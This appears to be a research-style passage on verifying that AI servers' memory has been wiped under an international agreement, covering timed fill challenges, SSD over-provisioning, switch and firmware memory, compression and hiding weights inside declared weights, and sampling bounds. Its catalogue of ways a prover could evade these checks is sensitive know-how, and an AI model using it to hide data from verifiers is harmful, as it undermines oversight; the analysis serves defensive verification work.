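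Suppose trays A and B each have 1 TB of memory and the prover wants to keep 500 GB of secret weights. If the verifier tests A first, the prover can move the weights to B, pass the test on A, then move the weights back to A before B is tested. The prover could also leave the weights on A, store half of A's fill on B, and fetch the labels from B whenever the verifier asks for them. Neither method works if both trays have to hold their fills at the same time, because the fills take up all 2 TB of memory and leave no room for the weights, however the prover divides the fills between the trays.

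The trays need different fills, and inspectors have to cut every link out of the group, including any to machines the prover has not declared. A tray that finishes early must keep its fill until the last tray has passed. The verifier should also switch unpredictably between trays and types of memory as it issues challenges. samdorey describes this for a single machine, where the program fills both RAM and disk before the challenges begin, and it would work for a group too.

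Each tray computes its own fill, so filling a hundred racks takes no longer than filling one if all the trays are equally fast. But all the trays must stop their other work at the same time. For a cluster of 7,200 accelerators, a 43-minute fill uses about 5,100 accelerator-hours, not counting the challenges and the reload. One slow or faulty tray would delay the whole cluster.

Amodo has not demonstrated a simultaneous wipe of several servers. samdorey reported the speed of the fill, but no tests with a cheating prover and no measurements of the challenge phase. samdorey had not yet published the calculations for choosing the challenges.

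### The status of the work

samdorey concludes that a server can securely erase its RAM and HBM in tens of minutes, even with as much memory as a GB200 tray, and that large drives may take tens of hours. The measurements make the first of these times plausible for an honest prover. Whether the erasure is secure still depends on the hash function, the margin and the isolation of the machines.

Amodo was apparently more cautious in its own status report. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for AI verification, Amodo graded the engineering work needed for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and memory wipes were the only item it rated "uncertain". *Fides* lists 17 workstreams in total, but its counts of 4 active, 6 not started, 7 not on track and 1 uncertain add up to 18, so at least one number is wrong. *Fides* has its own version of a memory wipe with random checks, but it runs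 entirely in software and provides no evidence about real servers.

Cankaya lists memory wiping among the additional defences in a larger verification system and links to an Amodo note about a first test. In summer 2026, Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* still listed wipes as current work, alongside a pilot, run on a rack of H200s, that checks AI outputs by recomputing them. As of early December, Amodo does not seem to have published any later wipe times.

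In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were working on AI verification of any kind, and that total spending on verification research for international agreements had been less than £15 million. tomsmilton runs Amodo and acknowledges the company's interest in persuading the British government to spend more.

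## Memory that a wipe does not reach

The schemes described so far assume that the verifier knows how much memory a machine has and that the prover can write to all of it. Neither assumption fully holds for an AI server. The wiping program needs memory to run in, firmware and network equipment have their own memory, and flash drives contain more flash than they report. A prover may also have installed undeclared memory. Cankaya lists evasion through flash that a wipe cannot erase as an open question.

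Even a small amount of memory that the wipe misses in each tray matters, because a model can be split across many trays. Across the 1,800 trays of a hundred GB300 racks, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up only 278 MB per tray, and a 12 TB training state takes up 6.7 GB.

### The operating system and the wiping program

The test on the Raspberry Pi left at most about 150 MB of RAM unwiped. For larger machines, samdorey expects a minimal Linux image to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, though limiting what the GPU drivers add will take more work. If every tray left 1 GiB unwiped, a hundred racks would have 1.9 TB of unwiped memory, nearly four times the size of the 4-bit model. Not all of that could hold hidden data, because the kernel and drivers occupy part of it and must stay there to answer the challenges.

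Computing the fill takes little additional memory. With the 2 MiB chunks from the H200 test, 32 threads would need 64 MiB even if each used a full chunk of memory for intermediate results.

On newer machines such as GB200 and GB300 systems, the main processor and the GPU can address each other's memory directly, which is impossible with GPUs connected over PCIe. According to NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)*, the default setting lets the operating system manage GPU memory along with its own. Linux could then place some of its own data in the GPU's memory (HBM), so a wiping program has to keep Linux from using HBM or count the data it puts there.

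### Firmware, controllers and switches

A server contains several smaller computers, including the management controller, which lets operators start, monitor and repair the machine remotely, even when the main processors are off. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 rack list separate firmware for the power shelves and for the management controller, boot system and programmable chips in the switch trays. A wiping program on the main processors does not normally write to these devices' memory, and overwriting the boot firmware would leave a machine unable to restart.

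The verifier cannot work out this part of the residue without knowing how much memory the network adapters and data processing units have. It could rule out the 4-bit model across a hundred racks only if all the small devices in a tray had less than 278 MB of usable memory in total, but a single data processing unit almost certainly has more.

The verifier could ask the manufacturer for an inventory of the hardware's memory. NVIDIA (2025) publishes a "certificate of volatility" for its Jetson Thor embedded modules, which separately lists the memory that loses its contents without power and the memory that keeps them. A similar document for every part of a rack would show what memory the manufacturer installed, but not what the prover has added since.

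Network switches can have SSDs too. A GB300 rack has nine switch trays, so the 4-bit model would fit across them if each had 56 GB free, a modest amount for an SSD. NVIDIA's switch manual includes a procedure for wiping the drive, but it leaves the switch without an operating system, which an engineer then has to restore through a serial console. With a hundred racks, engineers would have to restore 900 switches after each wipe. The procedure also gives an outsider no proof that the data is gone.

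Network switches inside a group of servers can hold hidden data during the test and pass it back to the servers afterwards. Unplugging the cables that leave the group does not prevent this, because the switches stay connected to the servers. samdorey lists wiping the switches' memory as future work.

### Spare flash in SSDs

Flash cells wear out after a limited number of erasures, and a drive can erase them only in large blocks. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive's controller therefore writes the new version somewhere else and updates its internal table of addresses. Spreading erasures evenly over the drive in this way is called wear levelling. The old version remains in the flash until the controller erases the block that holds it.

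The controller needs spare blocks for this, so manufacturers install more flash than the drive reports, which is called over-provisioning. e-siber's *SSDs Don't Actually Delete the Data You Think They're Deleting*, a popular introduction, gives 1.1 TB as the typical amount of flash in a 1 TB drive. Other rough figures are 7% extra for consumer drives and 28% for enterprise drives. The computer cannot address the spare blocks, so filling every visible address still leaves that much flash for other data.

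| Spare flash, as a share of reported capacity | GB300 tray (34 TB) | GB300 rack (612 TB) | GB200 rack (311 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.4 TB | 43 TB | 22 TB |
| 10% | 3.4 TB | 61 TB | 31 TB |
| 28% | 9.5 TB | 171 TB | 87 TB |

Even at 7%, a single GB300 tray has room for four copies of the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

With the manufacturer's firmware, a drive's owner cannot read the spare blocks without removing the chips. But a state can write its own firmware and turn the spare flash into a hidden second drive. The visible part would still hold the complete fill and pass every challenge.

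*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested erasure methods by reading the flash chips directly. Overwriting the whole visible drive twice usually, but not always, removed the old data. The drives' built-in erase commands were effective when manufacturers had implemented them correctly, but some had not. None of the methods designed for erasing single files from hard disks was effective on SSDs.

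A second pass would double the time for the slowest part of a wipe. It would help only against data left behind by accident, because malicious firmware can protect the same blocks through any number of passes.

### What the NIST guidance offers

The US standards agency NIST publishes the best-known guidance on erasing storage, SP 800-88. The latest revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It no longer describes erasure techniques, apart from advice on erasing encryption keys. Instead, it recommends that organisations follow the standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard they have approved (NIST, 2025).

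SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, summarises the three levels of erasure defined in IEEE 2883. After a "clear", nobody can read the data from the device. After a "purge", nobody can recover it even by taking the device apart and reading the flash directly. The third level is physical destruction. KillDisk, which sells erasure software, acknowledges that under the new guidance a computer cannot purge a flash drive by overwriting it, since wear levelling and over-provisioning put some of the flash out of reach, so the drive has to purge itself with its own commands.

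These commands are much faster than a fill. SNIA says a block erase can clear a whole SSD in seconds to minutes. Cryptographic erase takes a few seconds because the drive already encrypts everything it stores and only has to destroy the key. A third command overwrites physical locations as well as visible ones, but SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?* advises against simple overwriting of flash because it wears out the drive.

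The guidance is written for owners who want their data erased, but a cheating prover wants to keep it. The prover's firmware carries out the purge and reports the result, so a modified drive can report success without erasing anything, or keep a copy of the encryption key. A purge before the fill would still be worthwhile because it takes little time and removes data left behind by accident, but the verifier cannot treat the drive's report as proof.

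### One gibibyte or 100 terabytes

In August 2026, a reader of Amodo's results estimated that a wipe would leave about 110 TB unwiped in a GB200 rack. The estimate counts spare flash that a prover could use after rewriting the firmware of its SSD controllers. By contrast, samdorey's target of less than 1 GiB depends on shrinking the Linux image, which reduces the memory that the operating system occupies but does not affect spare flash. A wipe could therefore meet that target in one machine's main memory while leaving tens of terabytes in the rack's drives.

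The estimate of 110 TB is probably too high. It assumes that a column in Amodo's table gives amounts per device, which is uncertain. It is also 35% of the drives' reported 311 TB, while the usual range of 7% to 28% would give 22 to 87 TB. But even 22 TB would hold the 12 TB training state, so a wipe that leaves the drives in the rack cannot rule out a hidden frontier model if the prover can modify the drives' firmware.

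The 1 GiB figure also needs care, since it leaves out the switches and Amodo has not yet shown it on a server.

### Inspecting a sample of machines

A wipe also misses hardware that the verifier does not know about. Lenovo Press lists up to eight drives for a GB300 tray, so a prover that declares four and installs eight has 15 TB of undeclared storage. Memory modules are harder to hide, but the operating system reads the amount of DRAM from the boot firmware, which the prover can alter. One undeclared 64 GB module could hold a 128-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

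Filling more devices, such as the switches, would extend the cryptographic proof to them, provided inspectors had confirmed their memory capacity. The other remedies replace the proof with physical inspection, so the verifier has to rely on what its inspectors found by looking at the hardware, X-raying it or taking it apart.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the institute that published Cankaya's system overview, recommends unannounced inspections of randomly chosen hardware. Opening a server interrupts its work but reveals undeclared drives, which MIRI mentions as a possible way to evade scheduled wipes. If a share p of the machines has been modified and an inspection always finds the modification, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of n is

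1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the machines contain an extra drive, opening 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one.

Sampling works much better against cheating that involves many machines than against a prover hiding a single model, which can take far fewer than 1% of the machines. Four extra drives in one tray can hold the whole 12 TB training state. In a cluster of 1,800 trays, inspectors who opened 299 would find that tray only 17% of the time. To reach 95%, they would have to open 1,710 trays, or draw a fresh sample of 299 on 17 occasions while the drives stayed in the cluster.

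MIRI relies partly on deterrence. It assumes that the prover wants to stay undetected, so a single discovery would mean failure. A 17% risk of discovery at every inspection might then be enough to deter the prover, depending on what it expects to gain from the hidden model and what it would lose if caught.

Opening a tray will not reveal that a drive contains twice as much flash as its label states. Inspectors can X-ray the drive and compare it with one known to be genuine, as electronics companies already do to find counterfeit parts, or they can take it apart. MIRI estimates that destructive inspection of ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time, and is unsure whether even this would favour the inspector over a skilled adversary. A sample of ten gives a 95% chance of detection only if at least about 26% of the racks have been modified. MIRI suggests concentrating on parts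 that are cheap to replace and useful for hiding things, a description that fits SSDs better than almost anything else in the rack.

### Removing or replacing the drives

Taking the SSDs out of the racks would eliminate both their spare flash and the slowest part of the fill. One of Plan A's writers suggested this in reply to the 110 TB estimate. SSDs would be allowed only outside the racks that run the models, and after each wipe the racks would load approved weights from a separate store over fast links. The trays could boot over the network, as the Raspberry Pi did.

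Inspectors would then have to confirm that every drive bay is empty, including the slot for the boot drive. This is simpler than measuring the flash inside a drive, but it has to cover every tray, since a single drive can hold a model. The verifier would also need a way to check the separate store.

The prover could replace the local drives in servers that need them. Enterprise SSDs cost roughly $0.08 to $0.15 per gigabyte in 2026, so new drives for a GB300 rack with 612 TB would cost $49,000 to $92,000, or about 1% to 2% of the $4 million MIRI assumes a rack costs. This is reasonable for a single wipe at the start of an agreement, but the cost would add up quickly if the prover had to replace the drives every week.

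The verifier must also know that the new drives are empty and unmodified. It could choose them at random from a larger batch and have inspectors take some of the others apart. If the verifier supplied the drives itself, the prover would have to worry that they were designed to steal its weights. The old drives contain the prover's secrets, so the simplest solution is to shred them while inspectors watch.

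### Cutting the power

HBM, DRAM and caches lose their contents without power, but not immediately. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) reports that DRAM retains data for seconds to minutes at room temperature and can retain it for a week when cooled with liquid nitrogen. *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (Skorobogatov, 2002) reports that SRAM, the type of memory used for caches, can also retain data at room temperature. Switching a rack off for half an hour would probably be much longer than necessary, but these measurements are older than HBM and the DRAM in current servers, so the verifier should repeat them on the servers' own memory.

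Inspectors would have to rule out extra cooling and hidden backup power. DRAM loses data because its cells leak charge, but cooling slows the leak, and modern chips can refresh themselves with a little power. A small battery inside the server could therefore preserve a secret model while the main power is off.

For racks without SSDs, the same Plan A writer suggested that a power cut might replace the fill. It could be faster than Amodo's estimated 43 minutes, and it would erase volatile memory that the fill misses, such as undeclared DRAM modules, the memory of network adapters and the space occupied by the operating system. But a fill overwrites declared memory even if the prover has connected it to a hidden battery. Doing both would be safer than doing only one, and would add little downtime compared with filling the drives. Any flash left in the servers, controllers or switches would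 still need a separate check.

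## Checking memory that holds declared data

A server cannot do any work while its memory is full of noise, so each wipe interrupts its work. Between wipes, the memory holds approved weights and the data of the current job. A verifier that could check the memory in this state would need fewer wipes.

A timed challenge can show that certain data is present or that no free memory is left, and Cankaya separates the two. Proving the first also proves the second only if the data fills the entire memory and the prover cannot store it in less space. This is true of random noise but not of model weights.

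### Challenges to the declared weights

Before the server starts work, the prover gives the verifier a hash of each block of the approved weights. This commits the prover to one set of weights without revealing them. The verifier can then name a random block, send a fresh random value and require a keyed hash of the block before the timeout. Cankaya would handle these answers like the records from the network monitors, so only hashes leave the building. The prover later enters a random sample of the underlying data into an isolated auditing environment at its own site, and the environment checks that the data match the hashes.

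These challenges cause almost no downtime. The prover also can't recompute a missing block from a seed, since regenerating trained weights would mean repeating the training. But help from other machines is a bigger problem than in a wipe, where the verifier can give every server a different fill. Thousands of servers may hold the same approved weights, and any of them can answer for the others.

A working server also stores more than the weights. A running model needs memory for intermediate results and for a key-value cache, which holds data about the text processed so far in each conversation. The cache grows with every token, and the verifier cannot know in advance what it should contain. Cankaya lists as an open research question how to design a challenge protocol that covers enough kinds of data to allow mostly normal operation.

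### The space that compression frees

Developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the number's rough size and seven bits for its digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that each exponent contains only about 2.6 bits of information, because a few values are very common and most never occur. They gave the common exponents short codes and left the other bits unchanged. This cut Llama-3.3-70B's memory use from 141.11 GB to 96.14 GB without changing a single bit of its output.

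Compressing a model that would otherwise fill the 141 GB of an H200 saves 45 GB. An accelerator that seems to be full of declared weights could therefore also hold a 90-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. If 16-bit weights filled the HBM of a GB300 rack, compressing them would free about 6.4 TB, enough for the smaller of the two trillion-parameter training states described earlier.

Lossless compression saves less space in other formats. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a saving of up to 26.9% for 8-bit floating-point weights. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), Tan, Chen and colleagues measured models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They found that AWQ and SmoothQuant, two widely used methods of rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits, produce files about 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as necessary.

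| Format of the declared weights | Lossless saving | Space freed in 141 GB | Hidden model that fits, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 32% | 45 GB | 90 billion parameters |
| 8-bit floating point | up to 27% | up to 38 GB | up to 76 billion |
| AWQ or SmoothQuant | 9–23% | 13–33 GB | 26–65 billion |

Tan and colleagues also report six- to tenfold savings for plain 4-bit formats. A tenfold saving would leave 0.4 bits per weight, which is possible only if rounding has given most weights the same value. A model damaged that badly would probably be useless, so the figures for AWQ and SmoothQuant are a better guide.

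The verifier cannot rely on compression to slow the server down. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ZipServ* that seven neighbouring exponent values cover 97.1% of the weights on average. Their format gives each weight a 3-bit code for its exponent and stores the rare exceptions in full, using about 11.2 bits per weight. The GPU has less data to read, and models ran 1.22 times as fast on average as with vLLM, a leading program for serving them. The format packs weights in tiles of 64, so a prover can answer a challenge by unpacking only the tiles it needs. That should take far less than the one-millisecond timeout in samdorey's tests.

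A prover could also hide data inside the declared weights. Before submitting a 70-billion-parameter model for approval, it could replace the last four bits of every 16-bit weight with a 4-bit version of another model of the same size. The declared model would probably still work well, because each weight would keep three of its seven mantissa bits, as many as a common 8-bit format has. The prover would then pass every challenge while storing 35 GB of secret weights. The verifier could prevent this by having the last bits of each weight overwritten with random values before approval.

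### Compressing first and filling the rest

The verifier could instead require the prover to store the declared weights in the smallest known form and fill the freed space with noise. Tan and colleagues compressed weights to within 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter of the limit they calculated. For 70 billion parameters, that leaves 0.09 to 0.9 GB of slack, compared with 45 GB for uncompressed weights.

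The limit comes from counting how often each value occurs. *LCT* (2026) uses the same approach to calculate that numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to bfloat16 contain 10.464 bits each, so coding them one at a time can save at most 34.6%. A method that exploited relations between weights might save more. No proof rules this out, and a state might keep such a method secret. Shrinking the compressed Llama model by another 1% would free almost 1 GB per accelerator, or about 7 TB across 7,200 accelerators.

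The H100 test by Monfared and colleagues already combined a block of noise with a running language model, but the noise takes up useful memory. Zhang and colleagues found that their compression frees enough memory for conversations 5 to 13 times as long on the same GPU, but a prover that had to fill that memory would lose this benefit. The check would also not cover the key-value cache, unless the verifier kept it very small.

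### Encodings that the prover cannot compress

Encrypting the weights would make them look random, but the prover needs the key to run the model. With the key, it can store the weights in compressed form and re-encrypt a block whenever the verifier asks for it. *Incompressible Encodings* (Moran and Wichs, 2020) describes an encoding that avoids this problem. Anyone can decode the encoded data, but nobody can efficiently compress it by a significant amount, even with access to the original data. It is only slightly larger than the original.

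One encoding scheme is constructed in the random oracle model and also relies on one of two standard assumptions from public-key cryptography. Even when someone encodes the same data many times, a cheater cannot compress the copies jointly. The verifier could therefore give every server its own encoding of the same approved weights, and a server holding one encoding could not answer the verifier on behalf of another server.

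The encoder uses secret random values, and a prover that knew them could delete the encoded version and recreate it from the original weights. So someone else must do the encoding, and whoever does it sees the weights. An isolated auditing environment might be able to encode the weights without showing them to the verifier.

Decoding is also slow because it requires public-key arithmetic on all the data. If every 256 bytes took one operation and a processor core managed a thousand operations a second, 32 cores would need almost five hours to decode 141 GB. An H200 can read the same amount from its memory in about 30 milliseconds, and it must reread the weights for each new token or batch of tokens. The method is better suited to a store of approved weights on SSDs than to the memory of a running model.

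Pietrzak's proofs of catalytic space (2019) put useful data inside a graph-based fill. In the basic idea, the prover combines each block of data d with a hash of earlier stored blocks:

stored(n) = H(n, stored(p₁), …, stored(p_k)) ⊕ d(n)

To read a block of data, the prover hashes the block's parents again and removes the result from the stored block. Because all the parents are in memory, this takes one hash per block, and many processors can work in parallel. A cheater that deletes stored blocks has to rebuild them in sequence, as in an ordinary graph-based fill. The data must be fixed before the verifier chooses the hash function. Otherwise the prover could choose data that cancels the hashes and leaves the memory full of zeros. Approved weights meet this condition because the prover commits to them beforehand.

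The prover can do this encoding itself, so nobody else needs to see the weights. But security again depends on a timeout and an upper limit on the prover's computing speed. Bursuc and colleagues' objection to proofs of space also applies, since preparing the data can take more memory than the proof covers.

Decoding is much faster than with Moran and Wichs's encoding but still slow for a running model. Decoding 141 GB in 32-byte blocks takes 4.4 billion hashes, which would take 3.4 seconds at the rate samdorey's test reached with 32 threads. Longer hash inputs would increase this time, while hashing on the accelerator might reduce it. The decoded weights also need a buffer, which challenges to the encoded data cannot cover. The buffer would be about 1.8 GB if the server decoded one of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers at a time.

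Both methods are for data that stays the same for a long time, so neither would work for a key-value cache, which grows with every token. In the catalytic scheme, changing one block also changes the later blocks that depend on it.

### A memory exhaustion protocol for an idle GPU

The December 2025 research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether cryptography can show that a GPU is doing little besides one allowed computation. Nathan Sheffield helped develop the ideas but has not reviewed the text.

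In the paper's simplest model, the prover has a computer with S bits of memory, and the verifier has one with a hundred times as much. A more detailed version adds the speed of the prover's machine and of the link between the two. The allowed computation runs for a fixed period, and then the verifier decides whether to report a violation. The author calls this a memory exhaustion protocol. It should catch a forbidden computation with at least 99% probability and never flag an honest prover. It should also at most double the time or memory the allowed work needs, apart from a fixed overhead at the start.

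The easiest case is a GPU that is supposed to do nothing. The random fill described earlier would work, but the note also gives a version with much less communication. The verifier sends a 100-bit seed, and the prover computes a fill F from it by a deliberately slow rule. The verifier then keeps sending new 100-bit values. The prover expands each one into a mask M as long as the fill and returns a single bit:

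(F₁M₁ + F₂M₂ + … + F_nM_n) mod 2

The mask selects about half the bits of the fill, and the prover answers whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The verifier reports the prover if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice the expected time. A cheater that has lost a few hundred bits and cannot rebuild them before the deadline is right about half the time, so its chance of passing twenty audits is about one in a million.

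Every audit uses the whole fill, so a cheater has to rebuild everything it has deleted, not just one challenged block. The note requires that rebuilding a share ε of the fill take more than ten times as long as the interval between audits. Creating the mask takes one SHA-256 hash for every 256 bits of memory. If hashing determines the speed, each block of the fill therefore needs a chain of about 10/ε hashes. For a share of 1%, each block needs about 1,000 hashes, and the initial fill takes as long as about 1,000 audits. Lowering the share to 0.1% makes the initial fill take ten times as long.

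The audits have to follow one another closely, because otherwise the prover could delete the fill after one audit, use the memory and rebuild the fill before the next. Each audit of a 100 GB memory takes about 3.1 billion hashes, so these frequent audits keep the GPU drawing power and producing heat throughout the test, even though it does no useful work.

The author calls the protocol "very brittle". The analysis assumes that an honest answer takes exactly as long as sending the next 100 bits, though the author admits there is no reason it should. On an H100, by the note's rounded figures, sending 100 bits takes about 0.1 microseconds, while reading 100 GB of memory takes about 32 milliseconds. A real protocol would have to base the timing of its audits on the GPU's speed.

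A separate disk and processor give the prover two ways to cheat. It could keep part of the fill on the disk, which in the H100 example delivers 10 GB a second. In twice the honest reading time, about 63 milliseconds, it could fetch about 0.6 GB from the disk, and a slower audit would allow more. The prover could also have the ordinary processor do part of the calculation. The author thinks preventing this with H100 hardware looks "fairly dicey" and suggests replacing the sum with a matrix multiplication, in which GPUs have a larger advantage. The note does not analyze setups with several GPUs, where one could help another.

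### Computing with a full memory

A prover that passes every audit may still have used memory full of declared data for computation. Suppose a memory location contains a random number r that the prover must preserve. A program can subtract r from its output, add a value x to the location, add the location's new contents to the output, and then subtract x from the location. The output has increased by x, and the location contains r again.

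Catalytic computation extends this trick to whole programs. The note defines a class of problems that a machine can solve with a read-only input of size N, ordinary working memory of size εN, and (1 − ε)N of borrowed memory that it must restore at the end. The note's protocols rule out only computations outside this class. For a wipe, the read-only input matters more than the borrowed memory, because a disk could supply a secret model as the input.

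Frequent audits make catalytic computation harder because the program has to restore the memory before each one. The definition doesn't account for this. The author suggests that a better definition might be that the prover has little free space most of the time, or that it must regularly erase what it has stored. The definition of a forbidden computation is too strict. Running an approved model produces intermediate values as well as the final answer, and a literal reading would forbid the prover from learning those intermediate values.

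### Extending the protocol to any job

To cover arbitrary jobs, the note proposes that the prover work only on scrambled data. The verifier chooses a secret scrambling rule and sends the prover a memory full of scrambled zeros, along with a program that unscrambles the data, performs one step of the job and scrambles the result. The contents of the memory look like noise throughout the job. At the end, the prover sends back the memory, and the verifier checks the result.

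The program has to contain the secret rule. If the prover could extract the rule, it could unscramble the memory, compress the contents and use the freed space. The verifier therefore has to obfuscate the program, rewriting it so that anyone can run it but nobody can learn how it works. The argument assumes perfect obfuscation, which the author notes is impossible. The author hopes that a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, would be enough. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

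Even the weaker form would make the job enormously slower, because every step would go through the obfuscated program. The author calls the analysis "very non-rigorous, and plausibly false" and suggests looking for a version limited to neural network operations such as matrix multiplication. The verifier would also know the scrambling rule and receive the final memory, so it could read whatever the prover had been working on. That would be unacceptable under Cankaya's threat model, in which the verifier may try to steal the prover's secrets.

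### Supervised installation as an alternative

The author doubts that the problem is "very well motivated". If the United States and China want some GPUs to run only one known model, they could put them in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each GPU together. If they want GPUs to do nothing, inspectors can check that a data centre uses little power and cooling. The author says researchers should first find out whether software-based verification is the best solution to any problem, and suggests listing the exact properties a verifier might want to check.

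Joint installation would not remove every reason for memory checks, because the technicians would have to trust the hardware and someone would have to guard it afterwards. But a wipe also needs inspectors to count drives and control cables. If both sides already allow this access, supervising the installation may be only a small extra step, whereas the obfuscation scheme requires a major advance in cryptography.

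### Accounting for work and memory

A proof of work shows that a machine has spent computing effort on a given task. In one test, Monfared and colleagues had an H100 GPU solve puzzles based on multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. The verifier can check a claimed product AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. With exact arithmetic, each check has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing a wrong product, so the five checks they used would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of all missing it. The puzzles took longer when a larger language model was running on the same GPU. But puzzles like these use computing time that the prover could otherwise spend on approved work.

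*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes using the approved work as the proof. The verifier recomputes a sample of outputs to confirm that they came from the declared model. It then reruns requests to estimate how many GPU-hours or gigabytes they need, and compares the total with the capacity of the prover's servers. Any capacity the declared work does not need could be running something else. The author promised a separate post on the method, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

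The post sets the target at more than 95% of the computing. Its author thinks a state might be able to hide about 5% of its computing in secret data centres anyway, so secretly using less than that on declared servers would add little. This threshold is far too loose for memory, because 5% of a GB300 rack's HBM is 1 TB, enough to hold two models of a trillion parameters each at 4 bits per parameter.

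The accounting is also inaccurate if the prover's software is more efficient than the verifier assumes. If the verifier assumes that 16-bit weights take 16 bits each, a prover using Zhang and colleagues' compression has 32% of that memory free. If the verifier estimates GPU-hours with vLLM and the prover gets the 1.22-fold speedup that Fan and colleagues measured, 18% of the computing time is unaccounted for. The verifier should therefore use the fastest and most compact software it knows of, but the prover may have better software.

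The recomputation step looks more promising. Repeated runs of a model can give slightly different results, which a cheater could use as an excuse for outputs that don't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that these differences come from rounding, and that software simulating the GPU can predict and reproduce them exactly. A later edit to the accounting proposal describes proof of memory and output recomputation as "probably workable".

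Physical measurements could separately estimate how busy a GPU is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns the electric current pattern of each declared type of work. In five runs, it raised alarms in 5 of 850 time windows, each at the start of a run. Hidden work alongside a declared model was harder to recognise. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale, while training, non-AI work, and hidden work running beside declared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Because the ranges overlap, a verifier would have to accept either some missed violations or some false alarms.

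Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a small open-source chip underneath the HBM that monitors all data going in and out. The chip could certify snapshots of the memory or check random parts of a declared computation, without having to infer the contents from timing or capacity. But manufacturers would have to build it into new accelerators, and both sides would have to trust the finished chip, which is the difficulty that memory wipes are meant to avoid.

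## How much hidden data sampled checks can rule out

The verifier can check only a sample of a server's memory, whether it holds noise or declared weights. A prover that drops a small part of that data to keep undeclared weights through a wipe may therefore pass by luck. samdorey gives most of the figures needed to calculate how much the prover could drop (a rack with 500 TB of memory, 32-byte labels and a one-millisecond timeout), but not the number of challenges.

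### From passed challenges to a limit

To make room for the weights, the prover drops part of the fill. Let f be the share of locations whose contents it can no longer return in time. The prover passes n independent random challenges with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the verifier catches it, by the same formula as for inspections of randomly chosen machines, with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

After n correct answers, large values of f are no longer believable. The sampling bound at 95% confidence is the value of f at which a cheater would have had only a 5% chance of getting this far:

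(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

After 10,000 correct answers, the bound is 0.03% of the memory, or 150 GB, which is still enough for a 300-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A hidden terabyte takes up 0.2% of the rack's memory, so about 1,500 challenges detect it with 95% probability. Lowering the bound to 1 GB takes about 1.5 million challenges.

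| What the prover hides | Size | Challenges | Longest duration | Traffic | Verifier's hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training state, 1 trillion parameters | 12 TB | 124 | 0.1 s | 25 KB | 3 s |
| 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 1 TB | 1,500 | 1.5 s | 0.3 MB | 41 s |
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | 3,000 | 3 s | 0.6 MB | 82 s |
| 300 billion at 4 bits | 150 GB | 10,000 | 10 s | 2 MB | 5 min |
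| 70 billion at 4 bits | 35 GB | 43,000 | 43 s | 9 MB | 20 min |
| 7 billion at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 430,000 | 7 min | 86 MB | 3.3 hours |
| 2 billion at 4 bits | 1 GB | 1.5 million | 25 min | 300 MB | 11.5 hours |

The durations assume that the verifier asks one question at a time and every answer takes the full millisecond. The traffic figures allow 200 bytes for each question and its answer, mostly for packet headers. The hashing figures assume that the verifier has a 32-thread processor like the one in samdorey's test and computes a separate chunk of 65,536 labels for each challenge.

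The first three rows apply to the large-scale undeclared use that Baker and colleagues want to rule out, and their checks require almost no resources.

The 95% is the chance of catching a prover that hides a given amount of data, not the chance that a prover that passed is honest. The latter also depends on how likely the verifier thought hidden data was before the test. If the verifier thought there was a 10% chance that the rack held a hidden terabyte, 1,500 correct answers reduce that to about 0.6%. With 10,000 challenges, a prover hiding a terabyte would pass about twice in a billion attempts.

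Cloud storage customers have the same problem when they want to know whether a provider still has their files. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that checking 460 random blocks detects the loss of 1% of a file with more than 99% probability, however large the file is. They add that spot checks miss very small losses, such as a single byte. Their remedy is to store the file with an error-correcting code, which repairs small losses, so that only losses large enough to detect do damage. A memory wipe can't use this remedy, because the prover could delete the redundant part of the encoded fill and rebuild it from the rest.

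### The verifier's own computing

Hashing takes more work than anything else in the table. Asking for several labels from each chunk would save work, but the extra labels don't help catch a prover that drops whole chunks. The chance of catching that prover depends only on how many different chunks the verifier samples. Even 1.5 million chunks are less than 1% of the 238 million in the rack, so the verifier does far less work than the prover.

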